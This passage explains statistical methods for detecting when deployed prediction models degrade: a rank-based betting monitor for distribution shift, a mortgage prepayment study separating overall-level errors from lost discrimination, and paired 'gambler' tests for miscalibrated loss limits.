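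*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests whether the distribution of U stays the same over time, whatever its shape. The monitor ranks each U among the earlier ones and bets that new ranks will cluster where past ranks did. New gamblers join with shrinking amounts of money, as in the restarts described earlier, which keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at or below 5%. In 10,000 simulated streams with a change after 2,500 cases, the monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in all the rest. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change everywhere, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the input space.

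This monitor can't replace an exceedance test. A model whose limits had been exceeded 9% of the time since deployment would not trigger it, but an improvement from 9% to 5% might. The guarantee also assumes that the U values are independent draws from one distribution, and Han and Qu's alarms on all 135 of their runs suggest that real streams often violate this assumption.

A model's predictions may all be off by a similar amount, or the model may have lost its ability to tell cases apart. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates these two problems for models that predict early mortgage repayment. When interest rates fall, more borrowers repay early, but the model may still identify which borrowers are most likely to do so. Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only the model's predictions of which loans were repaid early. Under a logistic model with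 independent loans, this removes the overall repayment level from the calculation.

Xu monitored two models, one retrained every year and one frozen in 2015, using Freddie Mac loans from January 2016 to August 2025. The monitor of the overall level first signalled in January 2018 for both models. The test for a weakened link between predictions and repayments never signalled for either. A more sensitive rule, which tests for any change in that link and allows more false alarms, signalled a decline for the frozen model in April 2018.

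For predicted loss limits, the operator can make a similar distinction by running two gamblers, one who ignores the features and one who uses them. If the first makes a lot of money by betting on exceedances, the limits are too low on average, and raising them all may be enough. If only the second does, as in the two-group example, the model needs to separate the groups, because raising every limit would protect the complex cases but make the limits for routine cases even more excessive.
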